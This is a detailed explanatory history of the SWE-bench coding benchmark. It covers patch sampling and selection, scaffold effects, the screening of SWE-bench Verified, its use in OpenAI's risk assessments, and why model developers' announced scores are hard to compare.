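Agentless's 40 patches are an example of sampling, in which a system makes several attempts at a task and then chooses one. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success and attempts are independent, at least one of five will succeed about 83% of the time (1 − 0.7⁵). But a system that picks one of the five at random still succeeds only 30% of the time, so the difficulty shifts from writing a correct patch to recognizing one.

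Repeated attempts at a task are not independent. A score of 30% is an average over easy and hard tasks, and a model that fails a task once will probably fail it again. Suppose a model solves half of the tasks 60% of the time and the other half never. Its average is 30%, but five attempts at each task would solve only about 49% of the tasks at least once. Attempts also share causes of failure, since a model tends to misread the same sentence or search the same wrong file each time, and an issue that omits a necessary detail causes every attempt to fail.

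AutoCodeRover solved 19% of Lite per run and 26% in at least one of three runs. If the runs had been independent, the combined figure would have been 47%. Agentless generated 40 candidate patches per task, which included a correct one for 126 tasks, or 42%.

Agentless submitted a correct patch for 96 of those 126 tasks. Xia and colleagues measured what each part of the selection added:

| Method of choosing among 40 patches | Lite tasks resolved |
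|---|---|
| Most common patch | 77 |
| Most common patch among those that break the fewest existing tests | 81 |
| The same, with a generated test for the bug | 96 |
| Perfect choice | 126 |

Agentless finds the most common patch by removing differences in spacing and comments and then counting identical patches. This works when correct patches match each other more often than wrong ones do. Sampling more patches helps only up to a point, because a common mistake is chosen over a rare correct patch, and the score stopped rising at about 40 patches.

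The generated tests made the largest difference. The model writes up to 40 small programs meant to fail while the bug exists and pass once it is gone, and Agentless keeps the most common one that fails on the old code. It found such a test for 213 tasks, but only 94 of the tests passed with the gold patch applied. The others were wrong or required behavior the issue did not specify. Agentless ignores a generated test that no candidate patch passes, which reduced the harm from these faulty tests.

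Other teams trained or prompted a model to choose among attempts. *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (Martinez and Franch, 2025) describes several such systems. Nebius, a cloud computing company, trained a critic model that scores complete runs of an agent and picks the most promising. AgentScope used a specially trained open model to choose among several attempts by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and reached 63.4% on Verified, the highest score of any entry using that Claude model. ByteDance's TRAE at first asked a model to pick the majority answer from a list, but dropped the method because results got worse as the list grew.

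### How much the scaffold mattered

| System | Model | Resolved on Lite | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| File retrieval, one reply | GPT-4 Turbo | 2.67% | $0.13 |
| SWE-agent | GPT-4 Turbo | 18.00% | $2.51 |
| AutoCodeRover | GPT-4 Turbo | 19.00% | $0.43 |
| CodeR | GPT-4 Turbo | 28.33% | $3.09 |
| OpenHands | GPT-4o | 22.00% | $1.72 |
| OpenHands | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26.00% | $1.10 |
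| Agentless | GPT-4o | 32.00% | $0.70 |

With GPT-4 Turbo, scores on Lite ranged from 2.7% (8 tasks) to 28.3% (85 tasks). AutoCodeRover used a slightly later release of the model than CodeR and SWE-agent did, but this cannot explain much of a tenfold difference. The range widened in December 2024, when a commercial agent called Gru reached 48.67% with a model that Martinez and Franch list only as GPT-4.

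In 2024, changing the model affected scores less than changing the scaffold. SWE-agent's score on Lite rose from 18.3% to 23% when Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced GPT-4o, while different scaffolds using GPT-4o scored from 18.3% to 38%. Improving the scaffold was therefore the obvious way for a team that could not train its own model to raise its score. Spending more per task helped less reliably. CodeR cost seven times as much per task as AutoCodeRover and solved about 50% more tasks, but Agentless solved more than either at $0.70 per task.

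### How the leaderboard worked

The SWE-bench team published the scores on its website, with a separate leaderboard for each version of the benchmark. To enter, teams ran the evaluation software themselves and submitted the results, the software's output and logs, and a file of basic information through a pull request on GitHub. The website showed each system's name, a date, the resolve rate and a link.

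Each entry had one final patch per task, so AutoCodeRover was listed at 19%, its single-run score, rather than the 26% it reached when a task counted as solved if any of three runs succeeded. But a system could try any number of patches before choosing one, as Agentless did, so two entries labeled as one submission per task could differ greatly in how much computing they used.

The maintainers asked teams not to let their systems use the benchmark's list of pass-to-pass tests while solving a task, because a programmer facing a new issue would not know which tests should still pass afterwards. Xia and colleagues had a model guess which existing tests to keep, and reported that using the official list would have raised their score from 96 solved tasks to 98.

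Teams did not have to explain how their systems worked. Martinez and Franch consider this a reasonable trade-off because it attracts companies that want to protect their methods, but it made many scores hard to interpret. Most of the closed systems that Xia and colleagues examined had released their patches but no record of the steps that produced them. Nobody outside the company could explain why one of these systems, OpenCSG StarShip, had resolved only 23.67% of Lite tasks despite editing the correct file in about 90% of them, far more often than any of the top systems.

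Published patches let others recheck the results. When Chen and colleagues ran several teams' patches in their own test environment, Aider scored 24.67% instead of 26.33%, SWE-agent 16.67% instead of 18%, and their own system, CodeR, 27.33% instead of 28.33%. Their environment had unsolved problems with two of the projects, so the official figures were not necessarily wrong. Still, the differences suggest that a gap of one or two points between entries meant little.

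### Who entered, and with what

In a 2025 study, Martinez and Franch examined every entry on the Lite and Verified leaderboards up to 17 July 2025, using papers, blog posts, code and LinkedIn pages to identify who made each one. They counted 178 entries from 71 submitters, covering 80 distinct systems. Companies made up 58% of the submitters, or 78% including partnerships between companies and universities. Firms with fewer than 50 employees were the largest group, with 50 entries, and Amazon, IBM and Google also took part. Eight academic submitters accounted for another 45 entries.

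As attention moved from Lite to Verified, the 500-task subset released in August 2024, the share of entries made by companies rose from 41% on Lite to 66% on Verified. The share with public code fell from 67% to 52%, although the top system on each leaderboard was open. Developers did not disclose the model used in 27 entries.

*What's in a Benchmark?* (Martinez and Franch, 2026) updated the count to 212 entries as of 18 September 2025. All 34 new entries were on Verified, and Lite had received none since June.

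The 2025 study also sorted the systems by how much freedom they gave the model. In a fixed workflow, people set the steps and their order. In a guided workflow, they set the stages but let the model make decisions within and between them. In a free workflow, the model chooses its own steps.

| Design | Entries on Verified | Median score | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed workflow, no agent (Agentless) | 14 | 24.7% | 50.8% |
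| Fixed workflow, one agent | 4 | 53.7% | 68.2% |
| Fixed workflow, several agents | 5 | 63.4% | 75.2% |
| Guided workflow, one agent | 10 | 56.0% | 70.8% |
| Guided workflow, several agents (AutoCodeRover) | 15 | 40.6% | 74.4% |
| Free workflow, one agent (SWE-agent, OpenHands) | 31 | 54.2% | 73.2% |
| Free workflow, several agents | 4 | 54.5% | 62.2% |

Another 16 entries revealed too little to classify. CodeR, which entered only on Lite, belongs with the guided workflows that use several agents.

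No design clearly won. Five of the seven groups had a best score between 68% and 76%, and the differences between groups on Lite were not statistically significant. Systems without agents did significantly worse on Verified than three of the other groups, but they include the original retrieval experiments with models from 2023 and early 2024, while many of the free agents used much newer models. Because the table compares periods as well as designs, it cannot show that agents are better in themselves.

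### Suited to software work or to the test

Some steps in these systems would help with almost any bug. Programmers also search by class and function, write a small program to reproduce a fault, and run the existing tests before submitting a change. Adding such steps improved both CodeR and Agentless.

Other features of Agentless also suited the benchmark's format. It can only turn an issue into a patch, and cannot ask the user a question, install a missing package or build a new program. It considers only three files, which is a minor limitation on Lite, where every gold patch edits a single file. Choosing among 40 patches also makes most sense when a hidden test will check the one it submits. *Agentic AI Software Engineers* (2025) still calls Agentless an AI software engineer, despite its lack of autonomy, but this treats repairing and extending existing code as the whole job.

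The fixed procedure also worked on Verified, which does not have Lite's one-file rule. Agentless resolved 38.8% of tasks there with GPT-4o, more than any other system using that model in the comparison by Xia and colleagues. OpenAI adopted Agentless to show what its own models could do on the benchmark.

OpenHands provides the best evidence that a general design could compete. It scored higher on Lite than SWE-agent with both GPT-4o (22% against 18.3%) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (26% against 23%), even though SWE-agent's creators had designed it for this benchmark. Agentless, which follows a narrower procedure, scored higher still and for less money. Martinez and Franch make a similar distinction between research systems such as SWE-agent and Agentless, built for SWE-bench experiments, and commercial coding assistants, which companies seem to have adapted to meet the benchmark's requirements.

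The wording of the issues affected which design looked best. Xia and colleagues read all 300 issues in Lite and found that about half named the file that needed changing. Agentless did about as well as the leading closed systems when the issue gave some clue to the location, but fell behind closed agents when there was no clue and the system had to explore. Of the 300 issues, 4.3% contained the exact fix, 5% proposed a misleading one, and 10% left out essential information, such as the wording of an error message that the tests would check. After the researchers removed these tasks, the systems ranked in nearly the same order on the remaining 249.

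## How SWE-bench Verified was made (August 2024)

While Xia and colleagues were reading the 300 issues in Lite, OpenAI was paying professional programmers to check a much larger part of the full benchmark. This work produced SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that OpenAI released with the SWE-bench team on 13 August 2024. OpenAI presented it as a replacement for both the original test set and Lite.

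### Why a safety team wanted a better test

The project came from OpenAI's Preparedness team, which tests the company's models for dangerous capabilities. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), the team rates each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical in four areas, and OpenAI may release a model only if its rating is medium or below once safeguards are in place. One area is model autonomy. OpenAI was concerned that people could use a model that acts on its own for large-scale misuse that is hard to shut down. A model would also need autonomy to copy itself elsewhere, acquire resources or improve itself.

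A model could reach OpenAI's medium risk level for autonomy by completing "well-specified coding tasks" with a basic scaffold. SWE-bench was an obvious way to test this, but OpenAI found in its own testing that some of the benchmark's tasks looked very hard or impossible.

Impossible tasks lower every model's score, so they matter less for ranking models than for judging whether a model has reached a threshold. If a third of the tasks are impossible, a perfect system scores 67%, and a team watching for the threshold may underestimate a capable model. Vague tasks also fit the framework badly, because its threshold refers to well-specified tasks.

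OpenAI listed three faults in SWE-bench. Some tests rejected correct solutions, some issues left out necessary information, and some test environments were so unreliable that tests failed whatever the model did.

### A task that was nearly impossible to solve

OpenAI's main example was the task scikit-learn__scikit-learn-14520. It concerns TfidfVectorizer, a tool in scikit-learn that turns documents into numbers reflecting how often words appear. A user noticed that one of its functions accepted a "copy" option but always used a fixed value instead. In the issue, the user linked to the two relevant lines of code and ended by asking if they were missing something.

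A programmer could respond by making the option work, removing it, or explaining that the behavior was intended. The project's maintainers chose to keep the option for the time being and add a deprecation warning, a message that it would be removed later. The hidden test therefore checks for this warning and its wording, which begins "'copy' param is unused and has been deprecated since version 0.22".

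The issue doesn't mention a warning. The maintainers chose its text in the pull request discussion, which the model cannot see. A patch would fail if it made the option work, or if it gave the right warning in different words. The automatic filters used in 2023 caught missing function and class names, but not missing warning text.

OpenAI also published an example of a good task. A SymPy function named kernS crashed on the expression (2*x)/(x-1), and the issue showed the input and the error. The test runs kernS on the same expression and checks the answer, so any correct fix should pass.

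### The Docker test harness

The SWE-bench team dealt with the unreliable environments first, with help from the Preparedness team. SWE-bench's *Containerized Evaluation Harness* (2024) announced new evaluation software on 27 June, seven weeks before Verified. The original software used conda, the lighter tool the team had chosen over Docker in 2023. In April, the team had specified exact versions for more packages, but scores still varied with the type of computer and the user's settings.

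The new harness runs each task in its own Docker container, built from three layers of images (saved copies of a system). The base image holds what every task needs. About 60 environment images add the Python setups that groups of tasks share, and an image for each task adds the project's code and any remaining packages.

To check the harness, the team ran it on the gold patches, which should always pass. They passed on 2,289 of the 2,294 tasks and on all 300 in Lite. Agents can also work inside these containers, running the project in the same environment as the tests.

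The main drawback is storage. Keeping every image takes about 2,000 gigabytes, though keeping only the shared layers takes about 100. With the shared layers saved, a 16-core machine could test a full set of answers to Lite in about half an hour.

Even with Docker, OpenAI limited its own risk assessments to the 477 of Verified's 500 tasks that it had validated on its internal systems.

### How the screening worked

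Containers could not fix vague issues or unfair tests, so OpenAI hired 93 software developers with Python experience to read 1,699 tasks chosen at random from the 2,294. OpenAI's engineers first labeled 50 tasks and used them to test applicants. The developers did not need to know the projects in advance, but they had time to study each one.

OpenAI's *SWE-bench Annotation Instructions* asked them to imagine that they had to fix the issue using only its text and the code, with no chance to ask questions. They were not to follow links or read the discussion below the issue. After rating the issue, they read the gold patch and the tests and judged whether the tests would accept every reasonable solution. Both ratings used a scale from 0 to 3:

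| Severity | The issue | The tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | It is clear what a solution requires | They accept all possible solutions |
| 1 | There are gaps, but also a sensible reading | They accept most correct solutions but may reject unusual ones |
| 2 | It is vague, and success is unclear | They may reject perfectly reasonable solutions |
| 3 | It is almost impossible to understand without more information | They are too narrow or too broad, or check something else |

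The instructions included the scikit-learn task as an example, rated 2 for the issue and 3 for the tests. Annotators had to explain each rating in at least 100 characters. They also estimated how long the fix would take an experienced engineer who had spent a few hours with the code, and they could report any other serious problem.

Annotators rated the tests on whether they might reject correct solutions, not on whether they might accept wrong ones, as had happened in 2023 with SWE-Llama's "lucky" patch for Requests. They could report such a weakness as another problem if they noticed it, but did not have to look for it. This suited a team worried about underestimating models, but left overestimation largely unchecked.

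Three people rated each task separately, and OpenAI used the most severe rating. It discarded a task if any annotator rated the issue or the tests 2 or 3, or reported another major problem.

*SPICE* (Oliva, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2025), a paper on automating this kind of screening, estimates that the labeling took about 2,265 hours, or around 27 minutes per reading, and that labeling 1,000 tasks by hand costs roughly $100,000.

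### What the strict rule removed

At least one annotator found a severe problem with the issue in 38.3% of the tasks and with the tests in 61.1%. Many tasks had both problems. In all, OpenAI removed 68.3% of the sample, which left about 540 tasks.

The rule can also discard good tasks, so this doesn't mean that two-thirds of SWE-bench was broken. Suppose each annotator independently flags 10% of good tasks by mistake. A good task then has a 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%, chance of passing all three, so the rule discards about 27% of good tasks. If the 10% error applies separately to the issue and to the tests, a good task has to pass six judgments, and the loss rises to about 47%. OpenAI acknowledged that the filter was probably overzealous and accepted the loss in return for more confidence in the remaining tasks.

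The annotators often disagreed. Oliva and colleagues measured the annotators' agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Alpha was about 0.2 for the issues and 0.4 for the tests, below the minimum of 0.67 that researchers usually want.

*Well-Specified and Well-Tested?*, a 2026 study from Zhejiang University, re-examined the same ratings. It counts only 61 tasks whose issues all three annotators rated as severely flawed, while OpenAI's percentages imply that at least one annotator flagged about 650. For the tests, the corresponding figures are 321 and about 1,040. Requiring all three annotators to agree would therefore have removed far fewer tasks, but it would have kept many that two of the three considered unfair.

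Better training might not have helped much. Oliva and colleagues tried to repeat OpenAI's method on 840 tasks from SWE-Gym, a similar dataset. Seven researchers spent a week studying OpenAI's ratings and seven weeks labeling, and met regularly to discuss disagreements. They put in about 882 hours, but their agreement never reached the accepted minimum. Programmers still disagree about what counts as a reasonable solution, particularly in an unfamiliar project.

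The strict rule also missed some flaws. The Zhejiang team reread the tasks on which the annotators had agreed and looked for tests that require an exact error message not given in the issue, the same fault as in the scikit-learn example. Of roughly 660 tasks whose tests all three annotators had accepted, the team removed 148, nearly all for this reason. Using three annotators does little to catch a fault that all of them tend to excuse. OpenAI drew Verified from the same 660 or so tasks after also removing those with vague issues, so some of the flawed tests probably ended up in it.

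Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, a review for the research group Epoch AI, estimated that 5% to 10% of the tasks in Verified are flawed. They examined 40 of the 85 tasks that none of five leading systems had solved and judged 14 invalid, then extended that rate to other tasks that few of the systems had solved. This method assumes that tasks most systems solve are sound, so it would miss an unfair test that models pass because they remember the original fix.

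### A cleaner test with shorter tasks

OpenAI kept as many of the longer tasks as it could and filled the remaining places at random from the shorter ones. The annotators' time estimates and Brand and Denain's counts of changed lines show how small most of the resulting tasks are:

| Estimated time for an experienced engineer | Tasks in Verified | Average lines changed |
|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 196 | 5 |
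| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 259 | 14 |
| 1 to 4 hours | 42 | 50 |
| Over 4 hours | 3 | not reported |

Only 45 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, or 9%, should take more than an hour, compared with about 22% of the original benchmark. Since OpenAI kept the longer tasks wherever possible, the screening must have caused most of this drop. The published figures imply that OpenAI kept about one in eight of the longer tasks and more than one in three of the shorter ones.

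Large changes are harder to specify and to test fairly. A five-line bug fix may have one obvious correct result, but a new feature involves names, messages and design choices that the tests may check even if the issue doesn't mention them. The Zhejiang study's data fit this explanation. The gold patch changed an average of 78 lines where all three annotators rejected the tests, compared with 14 where all three accepted them and the tests also passed the later rereading.

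The time estimates are rough. Brand and Denain report that METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, had engineers fix four of the tasks rated at under 15 minutes, which took them 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Four tasks are too few to correct the whole scale, and the engineers may have known the projects less well than the instructions assumed. The line counts do confirm that most of the changes are small.

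Verified also covers a narrow range of work. Nearly half of its tasks come from Django, compared with 37% in the original benchmark. Brand and Denain cite an Amazon analysis that classifies 87% of the tasks as bug fixes and 9% as feature requests. They point out that the screening removed unclear issues that a programmer might have solved with more context. In a real job, the programmer could ask the person who wrote the issue.

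Removing these issues was reasonable, because an agent that has to guess an unstated requirement is partly being tested on luck. But it also meant that developers could raise an agent's score more by making it better at finding and fixing small, well-described bugs. The benchmark gave no credit for noticing that a request was ambiguous and asking a useful question.

### GPT-4o's score doubles

OpenAI tested GPT-4o on the original SWE-bench and on Verified with several public scaffolds. GPT-4o did best with Agentless, resolving 16% of the original tasks and 33.2% of Verified. The model had not changed, so the increase came from the choice of tasks.

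An easier mix of tasks can raise a system's score even if the system is no better at any of them. Suppose a system solves 30% of short tasks and 10% of long ones. It scores 20% on a benchmark with equal numbers of each, but 28% on one with nine short tasks for every long one. To check for this effect, OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long they were estimated to take and compared scores within each group, averaged over all the scaffolds. These scores were higher on Verified than on the original benchmark, most clearly in the two groups under an hour, which contain most of the tasks. A larger share of short tasks would not explain that rise. Between the original benchmark and Lite, scores within the groups seemed to stay about the same.

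A rough calculation supports OpenAI's argument. Even if GPT-4o had solved none of the tasks that take over an hour, raising the share of shorter tasks from 78% to 91% would have increased its score only from 16% to about 19%. Most of the actual increase must have come from differences between the tasks within each group.

Unfair tasks may not explain all of those differences. A group of tasks that take 15 minutes to an hour includes easier and harder ones, and the screening favored small changes. The overall scores also suggest that GPT-4o could solve roughly 8% of the tasks that OpenAI removed. If it had solved none of them, its score on the original benchmark would have been about 10.5% instead of 16%. The removed tasks were therefore much harder for GPT-4o than those that remained, but not all impossible. The comparison supports OpenAI's view that SWE-bench had understated what models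 could do, but it does not show how much of the doubling came from removing unfair tasks.

### Verified in OpenAI's risk assessments

OpenAI began using Verified in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. The *GPT-4o System Card*, also from August 2024, gives a score of 19% on the 477 usable tasks and rates the model's autonomy risk as low. The announcement of Verified that month gave the same model 33.2%. According to the card, its result came from the best public scaffolds available at the time, so a newer, better scaffold probably explains the gap.

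Removing impossible tasks addressed only one reason the benchmark underestimated models' abilities. OpenAI acknowledged the other in its announcement, warning that outsiders might build better scaffolds after a risk assessment. Its framework therefore called for repeated testing.

In September, OpenAI's *o1 System Card* listed Verified as one of three autonomy evaluations for o1-preview and o1-mini, and rated both models low on autonomy. In January 2025, o3-mini became the first model that OpenAI rated medium. According to the *o3-mini System Card*, the model's performance on Verified showed that it could handle well-specified coding tasks, "which elevates it to Medium".

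This rating seems to have depended on the scaffold. A slightly earlier version of o3-mini resolved 61% of the tasks with OpenAI's internal tools, while the version prepared for launch resolved 39% with Agentless, a public scaffold. The older o1, which OpenAI had not rated medium, had scored 48%, so o3-mini would have looked weaker than o1 if OpenAI had used only Agentless.

OpenAI could still release o3-mini because the framework allowed it to deploy models rated medium risk. A high rating would have required the ability to do open-ended machine learning research, and o3-mini did poorly on tests of that. It scored 0% when asked to reproduce code changes made by OpenAI's staff, although OpenAI suspected that confusion about the tools was partly to blame. Verified could help OpenAI decide when a model had reached medium risk, but its small bug fixes provided little evidence about high risk.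 OpenAI later revised the framework, and its *o3 and o4-mini System Card* lists AI self-improvement among the tracked categories but no longer lists model autonomy.

### A warning about contamination

OpenAI also said in its announcement that models had likely seen SWE-bench's public tasks in training, a problem that the screening could not fix. Verified carried the same risk because its tasks were selected from SWE-bench. OpenAI also published the annotators' explanations, which added to the text about the tasks online by discussing particular files, functions and lines of code.

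The announcement recommended using other evaluations alongside SWE-bench, because any fixed set of tasks is limited and this one covers only a small part of autonomy. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gave contamination as one of the reasons for abandoning the benchmark.

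## How Verified became the coding score in model announcements (2024 to 2026)

On 22 October 2024, ten weeks after OpenAI released Verified, its competitor Anthropic featured the score prominently in a product launch. *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) credited the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet with "industry-leading software engineering skills". The first figure it gave as evidence was the model's rise on Verified from 33.4% to 49.0%. Anthropic said this was the highest score of any publicly available model, including OpenAI's o1-preview and systems designed specially for coding. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model announced the same day, scored 40.6%, more than the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

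### The scaffold behind the 49%

Anthropic also published an engineering post on how it ran the test. Its scaffold had a prompt and two tools, one for running shell commands and one for viewing and editing files. The prompt suggested an approach, but the model chose its own steps. It continued until it ended the task itself or reached its 200,000-token limit. Anthropic built the scaffold on SWE-agent's code and gave the model more freedom than SWE-agent had, whereas Agentless used a fixed procedure.

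The tools still took a lot of work. Anthropic looked for ways the model might misunderstand them and rewrote their descriptions to prevent this. Models sometimes lost track of which folder they were in, so the editing tool accepted only full file paths. To make an edit, the model quoted the passage to replace, rather than giving a range of line numbers as in SWE-agent. The tool made the change only if that passage occurred exactly once in the file, and otherwise returned an error message so that the model could try again.

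Anthropic tested several of its models with this scaffold, so the gain of 15.6 points, or 78 tasks, came from the new model and not from better tools. The new Claude 3.5 Sonnet corrected itself more often than older models and tried different solutions instead of repeating a mistake. The successful run described in the post took 12 steps, but this persistence meant that many others took hundreds of turns and more than 100,000 tokens.

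The post also describes failures that were not clearly the model's fault. In some, the test environment was set up incorrectly, and in others the model solved the problem in a way the hidden tests did not accept. The scaffold had no way to show images to the model, which made some Matplotlib tasks especially hard. The launch announcement gave the score without any of these details.

### From 49% to 96%

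OpenAI passed Anthropic's score within two months. It reported 71.7% for o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering, which it previewed in December 2024. Later launches raised the figure further:

| Announced | Model | Developer | Score on Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | Anthropic | 49.0% |
| December 2024 | o3 | OpenAI | 71.7% |
| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 63.7% |
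| September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | 77.2% |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 76.2% |
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | OpenAI | 77.9% |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | 80.9% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 81.4% |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 93.9% |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 95.0% |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 95.5% |
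| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 96.0% |

For a while, progress seemed to be slowing. Keenable's *In fifteen months, Claude went from fixing one in five GitHub issues*, a compilation of Anthropic's results, shows that the last five results, ending with Opus 4.6, together added only 8.7 points over nine months. Two months after Opus 4.6, Anthropic reported 93.9% for Mythos Preview, which it gave only to a small group of organizations that defend important software.

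The last three scores in the table come from the system cards Anthropic published with the models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 also lists 88.6% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 80.6% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. It has no score for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, because OpenAI had stopped reporting Verified by then.

By this stage, the score could no longer rank the best models. Opus 5 is not more capable overall than Fable 5, according to its *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026), yet it scored a point higher on Verified. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark from Scale AI with longer tasks in several languages, Fable 5 scored 80% and Opus 5 scored 79.2%.

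### The newest launches use other coding tests

Anthropic still ran Verified for Opus 5 but no longer featured the score. The Opus 5 system card gives the 96.0% in its text but leaves it out of the summary table, which has SWE-bench Pro and several newer coding benchmarks instead. The text of Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* does not mention Verified. It features Frontier-Bench, a set of hard command-line tasks, and CursorBench, which the company Cursor built from real requests to its coding assistant. The press followed Anthropic's lead, and The Next Web's *Claude Opus 5 matches Fable on coding at half the price* put Frontier-Bench in its subheading.

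On 9 November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the company's next models. The benchmark table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* contains no version of SWE-bench. Its two coding tests are FrontierCode 2.0 and FrontierSWE v2, and it compares Fable 5.2 with models from OpenAI and Google:

| Model | FrontierCode 2.0 | FrontierSWE v2 |
|---|---|---|
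| Claude Fable 5.2 | 49.1% | 69.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 62.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 65.5% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 41.1% | 61.2% |

FrontierCode comes from Cognition, which had advertised Devin with a SWE-bench score in 2024. Like SWE-bench, it takes its tasks from real pull requests and runs hidden tests, but it also grades code quality. Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0, almost the same as Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on Verified two years earlier, so developers again have a test on which their models have plenty of room to improve.

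Verified had faults, but it was public and anyone could run it. Some newer tests are private. Ganhotra points out in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (2026) that OpenAI's April 2026 launch of GPT-5.5 included a score of 73.1% on an internal benchmark called Expert-SWE. OpenAI compared this score only with its own previous model's 68.5% and did not say what the benchmark contained.

### Why announced scores are hard to compare

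Verified uses the same tasks and tests for every model, but each developer decides how to run its own model on them. A launch table usually combines scores produced in several different ways. In its system cards, for example, Anthropic takes most scores for competing models from the competitors' own publications or from public leaderboards.

The scaffold can change a score by more than the gap between rival models. A week after Anthropic announced 49% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, OpenHands entered the leaderboard at 53% using the same model. Ganhotra (2024) noted in *OpenHands CodeAct v2.1 v/s Tools + Claude 3.5 Sonnet* that by late December Anthropic's entry ranked ninth and OpenHands' ranked third.

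Developers can also use more computation on each task. Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab built CodeMonkeys to do this and reached 57.4% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Scores for this one model, including AgentScope's 63.4%, spanned more than 14 points. The Stanford group then used its selection method to choose among patches that several leading systems had already submitted, and scored 66.2%, higher than any of those systems alone.

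A model's score also depends on how much it reasons. Claude Opus 4.5 has an effort setting that controls how much text it produces while working. At medium effort, it matched Sonnet 4.5's score with 76% fewer tokens, according to *Claude Does More With Fewer Tokens*, an article on the model's release. At high effort, it scored 4.3 points higher than Sonnet 4.5 with 48% fewer tokens. A table that lists one score per model doesn't show these differences in token use. Anthropic ran its mid-2026 models at maximum effort.

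Averaging the results of several runs makes a model's score more reliable but does not tend to raise it. Anthropic averaged five runs for its mid-2026 models, and Keenable reports that the 81.4% for Opus 4.6 was an average of 25 runs with a modified prompt. Counting a task as solved if any of several attempts succeeds does raise the score. The *SWE-bench Verified Technical Report*, from the coding-agent company Verdent, gives separate results for one attempt and for the best of three. Verdent also found that single-attempt scores differed by up to 1.2% between the services supplying the model, with the same scaffold and nominally the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.5.

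Finally, some developers left out tasks that would not run on their computers. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a page on the group's own tests, notes that OpenAI used 477 of the 500 tasks for GPT-5 and Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A model that solves 358 of 477 tasks scores 75%, but its score on the full set could range from 71.6%, if it failed the other 23, to 76.2%, if it solved them all. The omission may also explain why two scores circulate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 63.7% and 62.3%, since 63.7% on 489 tasks becomes 62.3% if the 11 missing tasks count as failures.

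### Testing every model in the same way

The SWE-bench team and Epoch AI each test models from different developers, using the same procedure for every model. The SWE-bench team publishes its results on the bash-only leaderboard on the SWE-bench website. Every model there works through mini-SWE-agent, a simple scaffold that only lets it type shell commands and read the results. The team says it does not tune the setup to raise scores.

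In February 2026, the authors tested the newest available models. The developer and blogger Simon Willison welcomed the results because, unlike most scores, they did not come from the companies selling the models. Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, lists the top ten, which include three Claude models from the launches above:

| Model | Anthropic's score | Bash-only score |
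|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.9% | 76.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 81.4% | 75.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.2% | 72.8% |

All three scored between four and six points lower than in Anthropic's own tests. The order of the two Opus models also changed, but their settings may have differed, since the leaderboard labels only the Opus 4.5 run as using high reasoning. OpenAI's best model on the list, GPT-5.2, scored 72.8%. OpenAI's strongest coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, was missing, possibly because outside developers could not yet use it.

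Epoch AI gives models more help. Its scaffold includes a shell and both Anthropic-style and OpenAI-style editing tools, since each company's models may work best with familiar tools. Epoch tells each model how much of its token budget remains, and sets the limit high enough that normal runs do not reach it. To prevent cheating, Epoch blocks internet access and deletes the part of the project's history that contains the human fix.

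Epoch uses 484 of Verified's 500 tasks because the other 16 do not run reliably on its computers. Leaving them out could raise a model's score by at most 3.2 points, if the model solved all 484 and would have failed the other 16. The real effect is probably much smaller. Models had solved 11 of the 16 at least once on the bash-only board, and leaving out all 16 would change GPT-5 mini's score there only from 59.9% to 59.8%.

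Testing every model with the same procedure makes the comparison fairer, but the procedure still affects the results. When Epoch upgraded its scaffold, test environments and token limits in February 2026, scores rose significantly, and it had to test the main models again. The SWE-bench team warns against comparing results from versions 1 and 2 of mini-SWE-agent, which differ in how the model issues commands and in how random its replies are. Willison notes that giving every model the same prompt leaves out the quality of each company's own scaffold. A customer who buys a coding agent gets the model and the scaffold together, so the developer's own score may better reflect the performance that customer will get, if the product uses the same scaffold and as much computation.

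### How much a one-point lead means

Even with identical procedures, small differences between scores can be due to chance. If the tasks are a random sample of similar problems, the standard error of a score is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of tasks solved and n is the number of tasks. For a model that solves 80% of 500 tasks, this is about 1.8 percentage points. The 95% range is about two standard errors either way, so an 80% score is compatible with a true success rate from 76.5% to 83.5%.

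If two models at this level were each tested on a separate sample of 500 tasks, the standard error of the difference between their scores would be about 2.5 points. A lead would have to be roughly five points before chance became an unlikely explanation. In November 2025, the leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored within five points of each other.

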